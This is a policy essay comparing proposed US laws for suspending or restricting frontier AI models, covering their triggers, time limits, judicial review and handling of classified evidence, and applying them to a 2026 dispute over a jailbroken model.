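The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone, but a final order would need a written finding, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which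 the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Two other bills respond mainly to fears of losing control of AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would make developers keep the technical means to shut down their strongest systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by banning superintelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August.

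| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Time limit or other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | No suspension without a judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An incident has to happen first |
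| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal government | Before the release of any advanced model | The developer needs approval in advance |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials whom the law names | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the trigger for the AI Kill Switch Act. That trigger probably would not have applied in June, because using a jailbreak is deliberate misuse of the model.

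Leading senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the bill could let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and could give federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release.

### The case against such a law

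Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford to comply more easily than new competitors can, and have more influence over common standards. It adds that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too risky in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive.

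The argument about costs is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, whose audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Few small companies would have to pay for one. The argument about influence is stronger, because Anthropic has drafted a bill and a severity scale, and its bill would let developers pay their own evaluators. But the present system also favours large companies, since officials explained their August framework only to the developers they invited.

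Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* makes the opposite criticism, that the draft would make it too hard to stop a model. Sacks and Truthout could both be right, because a company may want rules that burden its rivals and rarely stop its own products.

The administration objects to licensing in general. Trump's June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and he said in September that existing powers were adequate. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A serious argument for this position is that a regulator that has to approve every model can delay all of them and will often know less than the developer. That is a good reason to reject the Sanders–Casar bill, but a much weaker reason to reject a power to stop one model on evidence of danger.

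The June order was a licence requirement, so the administration has already used licensing, but without published criteria. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set the standards and process if the federal government wants to block and restore access to models. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off orders.

### What should trigger an order?

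The FAA issues a safety directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. This test suits a hosted model in one respect, because all customers use the same model and a jailbreak that works for one will usually work for others. But the FAA often has evidence from crashes. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. With AI, officials want to act before the first disaster, and the harm depends on attackers, who may switch to another model if this one is blocked.

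The FRONTIER Act requires a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither this bill nor Anthropic's similar draft makes officials wait until anyone has died, so Truthout's description of a "50-death threshold" in Anthropic's draft is a little misleading. The FRONTIER Act's single-incident limit is a bigger problem, because a jailbreak that helped criminals rob hundreds of small companies of a few million dollars each might never qualify.

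The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not qualify for this exclusion just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, an argument that was a large part of Anthropic's defence in June. Under Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, two companies with weak safeguards can each use the other's model as an excuse. The bill's rule would not have changed much in June, since the real flaws in the Amazon report were already public.

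### Who has to prove the danger?

Amodei's three comparisons differ on whether a product needs approval before it is sold. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and an aircraft maker needs the FAA to approve its design. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator looks for defects afterwards. The FRONTIER Act is closest to the rules for cars, because developers could release models without approval and the Secretary would have to justify an order.

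ARI would let a court uphold an emergency order only if there is "substantial evidence" of severe harm. In American law, this means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, so officials would not have to prove that severe harm was more likely than not. That standard seems about right for a short order but too low for a long one.

An order to block a model should rest on a test that other people can repeat. The test should use a fixed version of the model, recorded prompts and harder targets, and it should include a comparison with weaker models. A jailbreak's success rate depends on who is trying, and the developer may change the safeguards halfway through the tests. Medical evidence is a poor guide for these tests because a drug doesn't change when someone looks for a way to misuse it.

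Who runs the test also matters. One option in Anthropic's framework would forbid an agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, the NSA's reported conclusion in June would not have been enough. This would protect developers from politically motivated findings, but it would exclude the officials most likely to know about foreign attackers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must always be able to act when private evaluators fail.

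The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a different weakness in an OpenAI proposal. Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Government testing would require staff, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises that bill for doing little to set up the office to run it. Officials who can block a model but can't test one would have to rely on second-hand reports, as they seem to have done in June.

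### Notice and time to repair

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days. If the company denies the defect, the regulator makes an initial decision and hears the company's arguments before ordering a recall. Owners usually keep driving in the meantime. AI needs much shorter deadlines, because attackers can start using a jailbreak on the day they hear of it. Repairs can also be faster, because the developer of a hosted model can update it directly, while a carmaker has to wait for millions of owners to visit a garage.

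The FRONTIER Act would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. That exception is necessary, but the summary gives no number of hours, so an official in a hurry could use it every time. Congress could set a default of perhaps three days and let a temporary restriction, such as sending security work to a weaker model, count as a fix. An official who skipped the three days would have to explain in the order what was likely to happen in that time.

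The Constitution may already require some notice. Gellis (2026) explains in *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* that the judge who ruled for Anthropic in August found that the Pentagon had also violated its right to due process by acting against the company before giving it the required procedure. But the case concerned a different power, and courts accept less procedure in a real emergency.

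### Emergency orders and their expiry

Some emergencies justify immediate and secret action. Suppose an intelligence agency learns on a Friday that a hostile group will use a jailbreak against power companies on Saturday. A hearing the next week would be too late, and a public explanation could reveal how the agency knew. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint let officials act first in such cases. Anthropic's draft does not, although the company's June framework suggested temporary orders that would end unless a court upheld them.

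The time limits differ greatly. Under ARI's plan, an order issued at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June would have lapsed at the same time on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court by then. If it had, the order would have stayed in force during a fast hearing, but not indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days, which is far longer than anyone needs to test a jailbreak.

American drug law grants a similar emergency power. The health secretary can immediately suspend a medicine that is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must make that decision personally and offer the company an expedited hearing. In 1977, Joseph Califano used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal build-ups of acid in the blood, but allowed about 90 days for patients to change treatment. Officials could not give a jailbroken model's users 90 days, because attackers would keep access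 too, but they could exempt vetted users from the start. In June, such an exemption would have let hospitals and software companies keep using Mythos 5 to protect themselves.

### Independent review and classified evidence

A company that loses an FAA certificate in an emergency has two days to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, whether there really is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. AI has no such board, and CAISI can't serve as one because it belongs to the department that would issue the order. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on federal judges in Washington, who are independent but can't test a jailbreak themselves. A judge could appoint a technical expert with a security clearance, which would be quicker than creating a new agency.

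The best precedent for handling secret evidence comes from foreign investment rules. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

A jailbreak case should usually need less secrecy, because the developer already has the model and often the prompts. The government could give the developer the full technical results and show its intelligence about attackers only to the judge. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no procedure for classified evidence. Congress should add one, because otherwise officials could refuse any request for reasons by saying they are secret.

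### Equal treatment

From 2015, the American road safety regulator coordinated recalls of Takata's defective airbag inflators across more than a dozen carmakers, starting with the most dangerous cars. It could find out which cars contained the part. There is no comparable record of which models a jailbreak works on, so officials would have to test the technique on each company's model. The results might justify treating the companies differently.

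Anthropic's framework would hold models of equal ability to the same standards and forbid officials from favouring or penalising a developer for unrelated reasons. Congress could make this enforceable by requiring officials to test comparable models within days of an order and explain in writing why they did or did not restrict them. In June, Just Security asked the Commerce Department for public guidance on the threat, the steps that would end it, and whether other models were likely to have similar weaknesses.

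Officials could also avoid these protections by choosing a different law. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But one of the grounds Lutnick cited in June was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so he might still be able to send an export letter on that ground. Congress could prevent this by applying the same notice, expiry and review requirements to any order that withdraws a hosted model, whatever its legal basis.

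### Should good practice count in the developer's favour?

Some members of Congress would resolve any doubt about a model's safety against the developer. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that OpenAI should withdraw its GPT-6 Astra model from public use at once if it could not guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) collects this and similar statements. ARI would halt development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. Van Hollen and ARI have a point, because developers judge their own safeguards and profit from finding them adequate. But applied strictly, Van Hollen's test would remove every frontier model, since none resists every jailbreak. ARI's rule could have kept Fable 5 offline for as long as officials and Anthropic disagreed.

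An AI developer that quickly reports, tests and fixes a jailbreak should face lower fines and get more time, but officials should still be able to stop the model if the danger is real. Aviation regulation works in a similar way. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days, but it can still ground the aircraft. The comparison isn't exact, because NASA removes the names from its reports, while a useful jailbreak report has to name the model.

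### The June dispute under two designs

The FRONTIER Act lets a cabinet secretary act before any judge reviews the case, while Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge to agree first. The table applies each to the publicly known facts of June 2026, assuming it was already fully in force.

| Date | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: Anthropic launches both models | Anthropic publishes a report on their abilities and risks, and a licensed outside assessor has access to its records | Anthropic publishes a similar report, and registered evaluators assess it periodically |
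| 11 June: Amazon's chief executive speaks to Bessent | Bessent has no power to act and passes the warning to Lutnick | Bessent passes the warning to the Commerce Department, the only one that can go to court |
| 12 June: Lutnick wants to stop the models | He must determine that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and give Anthropic a chance to fix it unless there is no time | The department asks a judge to suspend Fable 5, which stays online until the judge decides |
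| 13–25 June: the two sides negotiate | Anthropic can demand a hearing, at which Lutnick has to justify the order | Anthropic repairs the classifier, with Fable 5 online unless the judge has suspended it |
| 26 June: approved institutions regain Mythos 5 | Lutnick should already have lifted any order on Mythos 5 unless he can show that it is dangerous itself | Mythos 5 has stayed online unless the department had separate evidence against it |
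| 30 June: the new classifier is ready | Lutnick must lift the order if the repair meets its conditions | Anthropic asks the judge to end any suspension |

On the public evidence, the government would have struggled to justify a suspension under either design, because a few known flaws and one simple exploit are not an imminent danger to 50 people. But the FRONTIER Act requires only a preliminary determination at first, so Lutnick could have said there was no time for notice and cut off both models that evening, much as he did. The order could have lasted until 27 July, nearly four weeks longer than the real controls, so its expiry date would not have ended the restrictions any sooner.

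Anthropic would still have been better off. Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic on the first day what would end the order, which might have saved some of the weeks it spent negotiating. He could also have restricted only Fable 5's security work instead of trying to exclude foreigners. That narrower restriction would have fitted the danger much better and spared most users.

Anthropic's draft would probably have kept both models online throughout. That is the right result if the jailbreak was as minor as the company said. But if the government's reported suspicion was correct and a Chinese-linked group was already using the technique, officials would have had to prepare secret evidence, find a judge on a Friday evening and explain the jailbreak while the group kept using it. The judge might also have refused because the likely damage, though serious, was less than $1 billion.

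Congress could avoid the worst problems of both approaches by letting the Secretary act first, as in the FRONTIER Act, and making the order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a judge to extend it, as ARI proposes. In June, the government would then have had until Monday evening to take the NSA's findings to court. If the order was mistaken and the government could not defend it, users would have lost access for only a weekend instead of 18 days. The main danger is that the judge would extend the order too readily. American courts usually defer to the government on national security, and a judge without a technical adviser might have kept Fable 5 offline simply because officials said the threat was grave.
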